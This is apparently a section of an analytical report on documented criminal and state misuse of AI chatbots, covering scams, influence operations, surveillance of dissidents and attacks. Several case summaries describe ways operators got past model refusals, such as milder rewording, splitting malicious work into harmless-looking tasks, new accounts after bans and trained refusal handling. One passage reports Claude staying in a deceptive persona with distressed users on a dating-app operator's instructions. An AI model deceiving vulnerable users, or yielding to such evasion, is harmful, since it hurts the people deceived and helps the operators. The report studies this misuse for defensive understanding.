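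It is also unclear what AI contributed. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's press release names no tools and attributes the imitation of voices or images to "super intelligence". Heaton quotes the US Attorney as saying "artificial intelligence". Whichever term prosecutors used, they were describing software that copies a voice or a face, which is far less capable than a superintelligence.

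The opening email did not need AI, and criminals were posing as chief executives by email and telephone before voice cloning became cheap. Some of the $129 million would probably have been lost even without AI. But a cloned voice defeats one natural check, whether the caller sounds like the boss, and the group allegedly targeted thousands of companies.

Laundering seems to have been a business in its own right. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that one suspect boasted of having laundered $400 million, about three times what the group allegedly stole. If the boast is even roughly true, he was laundering money from other crimes too.

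Scammers also use deepfakes to pose as people who do not exist. *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) describes a ring that Hong Kong police broke up in October 2024. Victims first got a text from a stranger who claimed to have added the wrong number. They later saw her on video calls, with an AI-generated face, and put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform. Police said the ring took more than $46 million. A police figure is better evidence than a scammer's own claims, but it covers the whole scheme, and nobody knows how many victims would have paid without the video calls. The FBI recorded nearly $893 million in losses in 2025 from complaints mentioning AI, but nobody knows how much of that victims would have lost without AI either.

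### Scam networks linked to Cambodia

OpenAI has traced several networks to Cambodia, where criminal gangs run scams on an industrial scale. Its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes one network that offered implausibly high pay for trivial work, such as more than $5 for liking a TikTok post. Recruits then had to pay deposits, sometimes of several hundred dollars, to unlock larger rewards.

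The operators mostly used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese and other languages, including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. They probably didn't have staff who spoke all of these, so AI may have helped them target people they could not have reached before. But ordinary translation software could have done some of the same work, so AI may have added less than this suggests. Some recruits demanded refunds, which suggests they had paid, but OpenAI could not say how many people lost money.

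Another network invited people to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen accounts appeared to be discussing investments. According to the October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the scammers had written all the messages and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one block. A newcomer, who was probably the only real customer in the group, saw what looked like an expert surrounded by keen investors.

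In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a network it named Date Bait had automated some of its conversations with targets. Adverts aimed at Indonesian men with expensive tastes led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. The target then moved to the messaging app Telegram, where he received both automated replies and messages from human operators. A "mentor" pressed him to pay for one task after another, and staff used ChatGPT to write daily reports estimating how much they could extract from each man in a final payment.

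OpenAI describes Date Bait as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". The estimate rests mainly on what the scammers typed, which suggested that they had hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure, and not all the targets were necessarily defrauded.

A network called False Witness targeted people who had already lost money to scammers. It posed as law firms that could recover the money and as the FBI's internet crime centre, then asked for fees in advance. It used ChatGPT to translate its messages and produce fake bar association membership cards. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm issued public warnings, which are independent evidence that the scam was real. There is no confirmed total for the losses.

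OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that probably worked in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city on the Thai border. The network ran romance, investment and gambling scams, and its members also posed as police officers collecting fines. The scammers' messages mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not confirm these losses.

The network also used ChatGPT to manage its workers. It made adverts for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and visas, and kept records of employees' debts, pay deductions and disciplinary fines. Some conversations referred to apparent detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI could not establish what happened to any particular person, but the records fit well with public reporting on gangs in Southeast Asia that lure people with job offers and then force them to run scams.

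The adverts are also evidence that the gang still wanted people to do the chatting in 2026, although chatbots could already hold long conversations. Forced labour may be cheap enough that a gang has little reason to replace it. AI might eventually reduce the demand for captive workers or let each of them handle more victims, but these reports don't show which is happening.

### Selling companionship

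Some suppliers sell AI tools to scammers instead of running scams themselves. In its August 2025 report, Anthropic described a Telegram bot for romance scammers that had more than 10,000 monthly users. The bot wrote replies for each phase of a courtship, improved profile pictures, and supported scams against people in the United States, Japan and Korea. Its operators advertised Claude as the model with high emotional intelligence. The users counted are the bot's customers, not victims, and Anthropic gave no figure for losses.

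A case in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved far more automation. An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas that exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026. The apps limited users' matches and messages, and sold virtual coins to anyone who wanted to continue.

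Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks. Someone sending one message a minute for ten hours a day would send 8,400 in that time, so as a rough measure of the labour saved, the studio would have needed about 280 workers to match Claude's output. The studio's extra income is unknown, and Anthropic reported no losses for the users.

The studio still hired people to run roughly a quarter of the profiles. These workers made live video calls and followed users on social media to convince suspicious users that the app was genuine. A second AI model suggested replies for them to tap. The Hong Kong ring had used AI faces on video calls two years earlier, so the need for live video does not rule out automation. The studio may have found human callers cheaper or more convincing.

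The operators told the personas never to reveal that they were automated. Within a single conversation, the instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and the deception and the charges were not visible. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, however, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. The studio never lost control of the model, and Claude kept following the studio's instructions even when it had information that doing so was hurting someone. A much more capable system that behaved the same way would be far more dangerous to sell to a criminal.

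### North Korean workers under false names

North Korea earns money by placing computer workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The salaries help the state evade international sanctions and pay for its weapons programmes. Anthropic's August 2025 report cites FBI assessments that these operations bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That estimate covers the entire scheme, much of which would exist without AI.

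Anthropic found that these workers used Claude to invent careers, write job applications, prepare for interviews, get help during coding tests, and then do the job. By Anthropic's count, about 61% of their activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% was general programming and 10% was interview preparation. Around 80% of their use looked like that of people who already had jobs.

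North Korea used to train such workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send. Anthropic concluded that AI had removed this limit, because the workers appeared unable to write code or communicate professionally without Claude. Anthropic's examples, which it labels as simulated, include questions about how to use Outlook and what an emoticon means.

The conclusion may be too strong, because plenty of competent programmers now ask AI to write code they could write themselves. The questions about everyday office life are better evidence of a real gap. Anthropic does not report how many of these workers the regime employed before and after they had AI, and its suggestion that each can now hold several jobs at once is an inference.

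OpenAI's June 2025 report describes similar hiring schemes, but OpenAI was more cautious about who was behind them. It could not determine the users' nationality or location, and said only that their behaviour matched what others had attributed to North Korea. It identified core operators, who automated CV writing, and probable contractors, who worked on the applications. Some of these people seemed to be in Africa.

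The core operators also looked for people in the United States who would receive company laptops so that someone elsewhere could work on them remotely. AI can write the code and the CV, but the employer still sends a computer to an address where it expects the employee to be. OpenAI could not assess how often the schemes succeeded.

### People who ask a chatbot whether it is a scam

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that people were also using ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams "millions of times a month", and estimated that people used it for this up to three times more often than for scams. For every scam operation in the report, OpenAI had seen ChatGPT help someone recognise the scam.

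The ratio compares uses of ChatGPT, not money saved and lost. One request from a scammer can produce an advert that thousands of people see, while one check usually protects one person. OpenAI can also count only the scammers it detects, and its figures exclude those who use other companies' models.

Targets will also check only if they have doubts, which scammers work hard to prevent. The Poipet network told its targets to keep their conversations secret. The investment bank employee received a nondisclosure agreement with the first email, so asking a colleague or a chatbot would have looked like a breach of contract.

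## Case reports of propaganda, election manipulation and surveillance

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. It is hard to judge its success by how much material it produces, because propagandists, unlike scammers, can keep their jobs even if nobody responds to what they publish. AI has clearly made this material cheaper to produce, but there is much less evidence that it has won propagandists a larger audience, and almost none that it has changed an election. Governments also use AI to monitor people, which may matter more, because a state can watch and punish people without persuading them of anything.

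### Output, reach and effect

Accounts of influence operations often don't distinguish between output (how much material an operation produces), reach (how many real people see it) and effect (whether it changes what they believe or how they vote).

AI companies can get a fairly good count of the text their models produce from their own records. Once the text is on social media, they have to search for copies and rely on public view counts, which fake accounts can inflate. Measuring the text's effect would require comparing people who saw it with similar people who did not, and none of the case reports below includes such a comparison.

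Anthropic and OpenAI rate the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-category scale from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. An operation rates higher as its material spreads to more platforms and to communities, news media and public figures that it doesn't control. The companies assigned the ratings below themselves.

| Category | How far the material spread | Cases |
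|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Political tweets in Kenya |
| 2 | Several platforms without a breakout, or several communities on one platform | About 70 false news sites; Malaysian election platform; impersonation of an Iranian activist; Iranian social media comments |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Iranian propaganda bodies; Bangladeshi fake news; Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood; Rybar, a Russian network |
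| 4 | Mainstream media | Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic; Iranian articles under false names |
| 5 | Prominent public figures | Russian front organisation in Latin America |
| 6 | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | None of these cases |

The scale rates operations by the kinds of places where their material appears, not by how many people see it. An article on a regional news site can put an operation in Category 4 even if hardly anyone reads it.

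### Networks with few real readers

One network described in Anthropic's September 2026 report published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It had roughly 70 false news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on the articles. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. Claude wrote some of the articles and rewrote real journalism with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences.

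The sites showed no consistent ideology, which suggests that the agency was working for paying clients. There were 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, and they mostly supported its government. However, Anthropic could not identify a client and found no evidence that any government directed the work. Most of the articles it examined attracted little visible interest from real readers.

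The platform aimed at Malaysian voters, GTG-84005, was more ambitious. Anthropic found clear links between the platform and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. The operators used Claude to combine census data with millions of voter records and to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, with particular attention to race, religion and royalty. They ran about a thousand fake X accounts and a false news site called Malaysia Pulse. They also fabricated intelligence dossiers about an opposition politician and civil society groups.

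The platform's control panel let the operators choose how many artificial views a person's posts should receive. One request was for a million views on the account of Malaysia's prime minister, though this doesn't show that he knew about it. The panel recorded millions of views for a senior official, but Anthropic could not verify the figure. Even if the count was accurate, the operators' own accounts could generate the views, so it may have measured the operation's output rather than its audience. A client who paid for such numbers may have been misled about how many people saw the posts.

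Claude refused several of the operators' requests, including one that it identified as political defamation. The operators then negotiated milder wording so they could continue. They also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator. Anthropic found no evidence that they won the contract or that their material spread into real communities.

In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce false news in Bengali. The stories supported the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for them. Each run of the operator's program requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions, so the known total of at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories took only about a hundred runs.

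The operator meant the stories for livestreams to rural party supporters with limited literacy, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake." Investigators found matching videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, but no sign of an audience beyond the channels that carried them. The operation still got a Category 3 rating, one step above the Malaysian platform, because its videos appeared on several channels across all three sites. The ratings are weak evidence of which operation more people saw.

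China provides the clearest case of a large effort that reached few people. In February 2026 OpenAI described a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked for help discrediting Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead with other tools.

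The user's documents described what Chinese officials called "cyber special operations", with 300 operators in one province and equivalent teams in others. They also mentioned Chinese open-weight models running on the teams' own computers. According to one document, the user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (less than 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. The officials who reported these figures had good reason to make their work look successful.

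OpenAI found the campaign's memes and hashtags on several platforms. None of its YouTube videos had more than four views in late November 2025, and its most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. OpenAI did not rate the campaign on the Breakout Scale, but Category 2 would fit.

Some of these audiences might have grown if nobody had intervened, so the low numbers don't show what the operations could have achieved unopposed. Anthropic says it stopped several operations before they built a following, and the Chinese user reported that within days, platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi.

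### Operations that borrowed an audience

One set of tweets helps to separate the effect of AI-written text from the effect of an account's audience. In early 2026 or before, someone linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, used a single prompt to make ChatGPT write seven tweets. OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The most viewed got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827.

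The tweets differed in wording and the followers may have differed in other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment. But the same model wrote all six tweets from the same instructions, so the AI is unlikely to be the reason for a gap of more than 2,000 to one. AI can write an account's tweets cheaply, but the owner still has to build or buy a following, or already have one.

Anthropic banned four accounts, which it groups as GTG-24015, whose users used them to write and edit material for Russian state media outlets, including RT, Sputnik and RIA Novosti. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned local news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. A contractor wrote in Latin American Spanish, and an employee of a state outlet prepared captions and scripts for live broadcasts.

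Anthropic has high confidence that the outlets published and broadcast Claude's work. The matches it found range from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that went on air. Anthropic could not tell what share of the outlets' total output came from Claude, and it gave the case no Breakout rating. The Breakout scale fits this case poorly because the outlets would have reached their audiences without AI. Claude instead let each staff member produce far more than before.

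AI may also have made some falsehoods sound more certain. In one case linked to Russian state media, Anthropic found that a user had told Claude to remove its warnings that claims were unverified. Related outlets then repeated one another's stories, so a reader who checked a second source would seem to find confirmation.

A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to prepare daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner created in 2017. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, Wagner's former influence branch, after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. The project independently confirmed who was involved.

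Claude also wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and helped score staff articles to decide whom to dismiss. It refused a request to name real people as militants, which was meant to provoke the security forces into acting against them. The user then switched to attributing the claims to anonymous sources.

Iran's propaganda bodies also used Claude for this kind of office work. The three accounts in GTG-34001 belonged to people working for or on behalf of the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, a provincial office of religious propaganda, and a body called the Bina Cultural Observatory. The users produced manuals, campaign plans, databases of targets, and messages in six languages. One campaign during the 2026 war with the United States and Israel attributed false claims to American research institutes.

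The attribution is unusually strong because the users named their institutions and roles in conversation and put official branding on their documents. Anthropic confirmed several of the roles from public sources. The network paid to promote its material on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, some of them tied to the Revolutionary Guards. There is no estimate of how many people saw the material or how many already agreed with it.

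### False fronts in Latin America and the press

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two operations that hid behind invented experts and journalists. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian one Dark Clark and the Iranian one Bogus Bylines. The Russian operation has the highest reach of any case here, but it also shows why a high rating is weak evidence about AI.

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes the Russians' front, a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its local employees apparently did honest research without knowing who employed them, and much of what the centre published seems to have been their own work. The operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some of it seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.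 OpenAI did not say who was responsible, but the evidence suggested links to Politology, the organisation that Anthropic connected to the radio operation in Bangui.

The Category 5 rating, the first OpenAI has given to an operation it disrupted, was based on a hoax in Peru. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they posed as a regional education authority and got schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

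The operators relied mainly on a false email and an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians. They used ChatGPT to make some forged documents and audio scripts, but mainly to write reports to their superiors. Many of the claims about the operations come from these reports, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The claim about the Peruvian hoax is more credible than the rest because the press covered the hoax.

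AI probably mattered more to the Iranian operation. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and pitched the articles to editors. Roughly a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, Antoniuk reports, although that doesn't measure how many people read the articles. OpenAI could not identify the operators but thought they were probably working for hire.

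The same people also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few views or replies. OpenAI rated the comments Category 2 and the articles Category 4. This fits what OpenAI sees across the 30 influence operations it has exposed in two and a half years, where those that get material into real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the Iranians language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have struggled far more with this a few years ago. This is an expert's judgement rather than a measured effect, but it is plausible because an editor who might once have rejected an article for its awkward English no longer has that clue.

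OpenAI judged that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Google Threat Intelligence Group had likewise found in May 2026 that AI had produced no breakthrough in influence operations. However, both companies could have missed a successful operation.

### Elections

Several of the operations were timed for elections. Before Moldova's parliamentary vote of 28 September 2025, the former Sputnik editor spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu. Sandu's party kept its majority, but nobody knows how it would have done without the claims. The Kenyan operator was preparing for a general election in 2027, and used Claude to turn talking points into batches of 50 tweets that looked like spontaneous public comment. The tweets do not seem to have reached anyone outside a small circle of fake accounts and local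 influencers.

Researchers who start from an election rather than a banned account can look for material that the AI companies missed. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined known uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made the deceptive half cheaply without AI. The cases came from a public list compiled by journalists, so it probably missed most covert text, and the study predates the automated operations of 2026.

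AI has not visibly decided an election, but that does not show it has had no effect. A campaign that moved half a percent of voters could decide a close race and would be very hard to detect. Controlled trials can measure changes of opinion directly, but their participants have agreed to pay attention, whereas most of these operations failed to get the public's attention.

Some influence operations don't need to reach the public, because reaching a few dozen diplomats could matter more than a million views. Anthropic linked one such operation, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its operator wrote testimony for two people to give at the United Nations Human Rights Council as independent witnesses on Sudan, and compiled files on UN investigators who had criticised the Emirates. Anthropic describes such testimony as delivered in its list of trends, but says in its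 account of the case that it cannot confirm that any reached the intended audience.

### Why monitoring may matter more than persuasion

A propagandist needs strangers to notice a message and then believe it. Their attention is limited, so sending ten times as many messages may attract hardly any more of it. Surveillance, however, doesn't require its targets to cooperate or even know about it. Security services often lack the staff time to read, translate and compare what they collect, and language models are good at all three tasks.

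Suppose a surveillance office has ten analysts who can each prepare one file a day. If AI lets each analyst prepare 20, the office can follow many people it previously considered too unimportant. The files may be less accurate, but mistakes mostly harm the person in the file. The state can also act on a single correct file, by questioning someone or putting pressure on a relative, whereas it gains very little from persuading a single voter. Replacing analysts also removes people who might leak or refuse, which is relevant to arguments about AI-assisted seizures of power.

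Some of the Chinese operations that failed to persuade the public may still have intimidated individuals, a kind of success that the Breakout Scale would not measure. The user in OpenAI's case described a false obituary for a living dissident, Jie Lijian, and earlier news reports confirm that such material had spread in 2023. The user also described operators who posed as American immigration officials to frighten a critic. According to the documents, some dissidents had become less active or given up. OpenAI could not confirm this but wrote that such claims "should not be taken lightly".

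### Systems for watching dissidents

Anthropic reported almost all of the surveillance cases and found two main uses of Claude in them. Some operators had Claude read and sort material about people. Others had it write the software for a surveillance system, which could then run without Claude.

One operator in China, probably at a religious affairs desk, had Claude prepare files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. The templates included a heading for leverage that officials could use against the person. Anthropic says this unit once had many teams of analysts and had shrunk to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. If so, this is the most direct evidence that AI saved labour, but there is no figure for how many investigations the larger unit produced.

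Three other Chinese accounts used Claude for "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest and dissent. A municipal cyber police unit produced daily reports on sensitive incidents. Claude refused one request from a user linked to a police academy, but the user later got it to assign ten private citizens to categories such as close monitoring or coercive questioning. A local state security bureau asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and turned its methods into a manual for colleagues.

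AI can also supply skills that an operator lacks. One operator used Claude to approach people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur fighters there. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude wrote messages in the local dialect and translated the replies. The operator also picked out people with relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China, where the state could pressure those relatives. Claude refused several requests, including one about covert interrogation.

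Two Iranian units, together labelled GTG-34007, built software for a shared case-management system in which a person's file held their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. Claude analysed 155,216 tweets for that unit and helped to identify 39 opposition accounts to monitor. The other unit built a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool and harvested users' identities from social networks. Anthropic has high confidence that both units belonged to paramilitary or domestic security bodies.

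A separate Iranian operator, GTG-30006, developed spyware for use against people inside the country. The operator hid it behind pages about tools for getting round censorship and an invented Persian-language news brand, and designed the pages to deliver it only to visitors in Iran. This bait would tend to attract people who wanted information that the state blocks. The spyware could record what someone typed in Telegram and take screenshots. Anthropic saw the operator use Claude to build and test these tools but not to run live attacks, so the case has no known victims. Anthropic does not say which organisation, if any, the operator worked for.

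Claude refused nine out of ten of this operator's openly malicious requests, but did less well when the operator split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. Claude showed the same weakness with the two Iranian units, refusing their explicit requests for profiling but helping with much of the software. A database of suspects needs much the same code as a database of customers, so a model asked for part of a suspect database may have little reason to refuse.

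Opponents of a government can use these methods too. People working for media outlets of the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, used Claude to impersonate a real activist on Telegram and talk with his contacts inside Iran. The operators collected details of Iranians' locations, political views and arrest histories. The operation got only a Category 2 rating for its reach, but Iranians who thought they were confiding in a friend could face serious danger if those details leaked.

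All of these cases are better evidence of intent and saved labour than of harm. China and Iran monitored dissidents long before they had language models, and none of the cases includes an arrest traced to something that AI found. The operators' totals, such as the 6,388 profiles, may be inflated, and it is unclear how many of those people the units would have profiled without AI.

The strongest evidence that AI can add a large new capability comes from Mali. A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering on a system that lets the state intelligence service monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The system collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can produce a file on any phone number. The subscriber had the warrant requirement removed from the component that writes these files.

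Mali could perhaps have bought a similar system from a surveillance company, but that would probably have cost more and involved more people. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, so a target has good reason to fear such a file. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but this did not affect the system, which analyses people with a model on the service's own computers.

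## Case reports of weapons work and violence

People involved in bombings, school attacks and missile programmes have used chatbots, mostly for information, planning and software. They still had to find materials, build a weapon and avoid arrest. In several of the cases below, the attackers failed at these tasks or needed another person's help.

### Why physical harm is harder to assist

A hacker can download the software a victim uses, practise on it in private and try again within seconds of a failure. But someone building a weapon has to buy materials, and a suspicious seller may call the police. Building it also takes hands-on skill, which people normally learn by practice. A beginner may not notice that a step has gone wrong, and so won't know to ask a chatbot about it.

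Testing is also slow and conspicuous. Each rocket can be tested only once, and explosions attract attention. The risk of being caught grows at every stage, because purchases leave records and the attacker often has to turn up in person, whereas a hacker can work from another country.

Language models help most with the reading, writing and calculating involved in weapons work. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers lower barriers the most immediate risk in biology, because models can help people search the literature, reason through laboratory procedures and find out why something failed. Turning a digital design into a physical product still takes manufacturing. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) warns that chatbots may be lowering long-standing barriers to attacks with toxins, and cites tests in which biosecurity experts got strikingly detailed answers.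 These tests don't show that a beginner could act on the answers, so researchers have also run laboratory trials with novices.

Broekaert and Clarke, who are sceptical about how far AI will change terrorism, cite the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists tend to adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to conceal and available off the shelf. A chatbot fits this description far better than an advanced weapon does, so it is unsurprising that most of the individuals below combined a chatbot's advice with an old kind of weapon.

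### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Police and court records can show what an attacker typed and when. They are much weaker evidence that the attacker acted on the chatbot's answers, and they can't show what the attacker would have done without it.

In one early case, a chatbot mainly provided encouragement. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a loaded crossbow, in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He had climbed the walls and was stopped because an officer saw him. The Star's *A man was encouraged by a chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II* (2023) reports that Chail said a chatbot "girlfriend" had encouraged the plot, and that a court sentenced him to nine years in prison.

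On 1 January 2025, a US Army Green Beret blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, shooting himself just before the explosion. According to Fortune (2025), police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025) that the answers were already public on the internet and came with warnings. If so, ChatGPT saved him some searching. He also had military training. He used goods sold to the public, so ChatGPT did not get him powerful materials. According to Fortune's first-day report (2025), seven bystanders had minor injuries.

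The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 did far more damage. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges* cites an investigator's sworn statement that AI chat records show the bomber researching explosions in late January, nearly four months before the attack. Three days after that research, another man allegedly came to stay for two weeks, and the two ran experiments in a garage. Prosecutors accused the visitor of supplying large quantities of the chemicals.

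The chatbot may have made information easier to find, while a human accomplice allegedly supplied the materials and the bomber seems to have learned practical skills by experimenting. The Justice Department's account does not include the chatbot's answers. The accused supplier died in custody that June, according to Cliffipedia's *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*, so no jury will test the allegations.

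Someone who has a gun or knife doesn't need to build or test a weapon. A 16-year-old made hundreds of queries to AI, some of them about stabbing, before he stabbed three people at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, according to police statements in MCAC's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*. The court found that he had committed the acts, but a psychiatric evaluation had concluded that he did not understand them or their consequences. The queries are good evidence of preparation, but it is harder to believe that they made a knife attack possible.

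The 2025 shooting at Florida State University killed two people, and ChatGPT's role in it is disputed. WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) describes transcripts in which the accused gunman told ChatGPT about a failed attempt to date someone, then asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports the state attorney general's claim that the suspect also asked for advice on the gun, the ammunition and when the campus would be busy.

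Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. That is a prosecutor's opinion after an initial review of the logs, and Fortune (2026) reports that his office was still demanding OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats. A person who answered such questions without knowing of any plan would not normally be guilty of murder, so his claim depends largely on what the rest of the conversation revealed.

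### When the chatbot is a witness

An attacker who confides in a chatbot leaves a record with a company that may be watching for threats. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a person who went on to kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the company had considered alerting the police but did not, and that the attacker got round the ban with a second account. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Canadian police confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the shooting. Michigan Public (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community for not alerting the police earlier.

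In lawsuits described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), victims' families allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat and recommended telling the police, and that the company's global affairs team overruled them. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI has admitted enough to show that its monitoring detected the danger about eight months before the attack. These records contain much more evidence about detection than about any practical help from ChatGPT.

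In a Florida case, the same kind of monitoring led to an arrest. A 25-year-old investment bank analyst told ChatGPT how he planned to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's systems flagged the messages, and the information reached the FBI, which brought in local investigators. Internetua's *ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. Using ChatGPT raised his risk of being caught, perhaps a great deal, because no company would have seen his messages if he had run an open-weight model on his own computer.

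More cases will probably reach the courts. Police arrested a teenager in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with AI. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published that October by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute, identifies at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Some of these plotters may have used a chatbot only as casually as they would a search engine. But chatbots do not reliably refuse even blatant requests. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help planning such attacks from four leading chatbots.

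### An armed group with its own AI units

Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they told her that both main factions had set up specialist AI units, which put questions to several commercial chatbots and passed the answers to commanders. Most ordinary fighters could not use the tools themselves.

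Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State reportedly trained commanders in person between 2023 and 2025. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. The trainers supplied laptops and taught people how to deal with chatbot refusals, and the units switched accounts if a company blocked one. Because these users had colleagues to ask, they may have been less likely than a lone attacker to give up when a chatbot refused.

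Former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and better tactics. One said the group had once sent 200 fighters on an operation and lost 60, and learned with AI's help that sending only 20 sometimes made sense. The group already had weapons, recruits and places to train, so it could use advice in ways that a beginner without them could not.

Lack of hands-on skill was still a problem. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, one faction used AI to work out how to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. A group willing to accept such losses can learn by trial and error, but few other organisations would accept them.

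Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and does not claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. The evidence is former fighters' recollections, and some may have credited AI with improvements that came from experience or from the foreign trainers. It is still valuable because it doesn't come from an AI company, and accounts from rival factions agree on the main points. These accounts describe conventional weapons, though some interviewees were open to weapons that could cause mass casualties. ADF Magazine, a military magazine covering Africa, quotes Juelich's description of the use of AI as "institutionalized", which seems fair given the units and the training.

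### Weapons programmes

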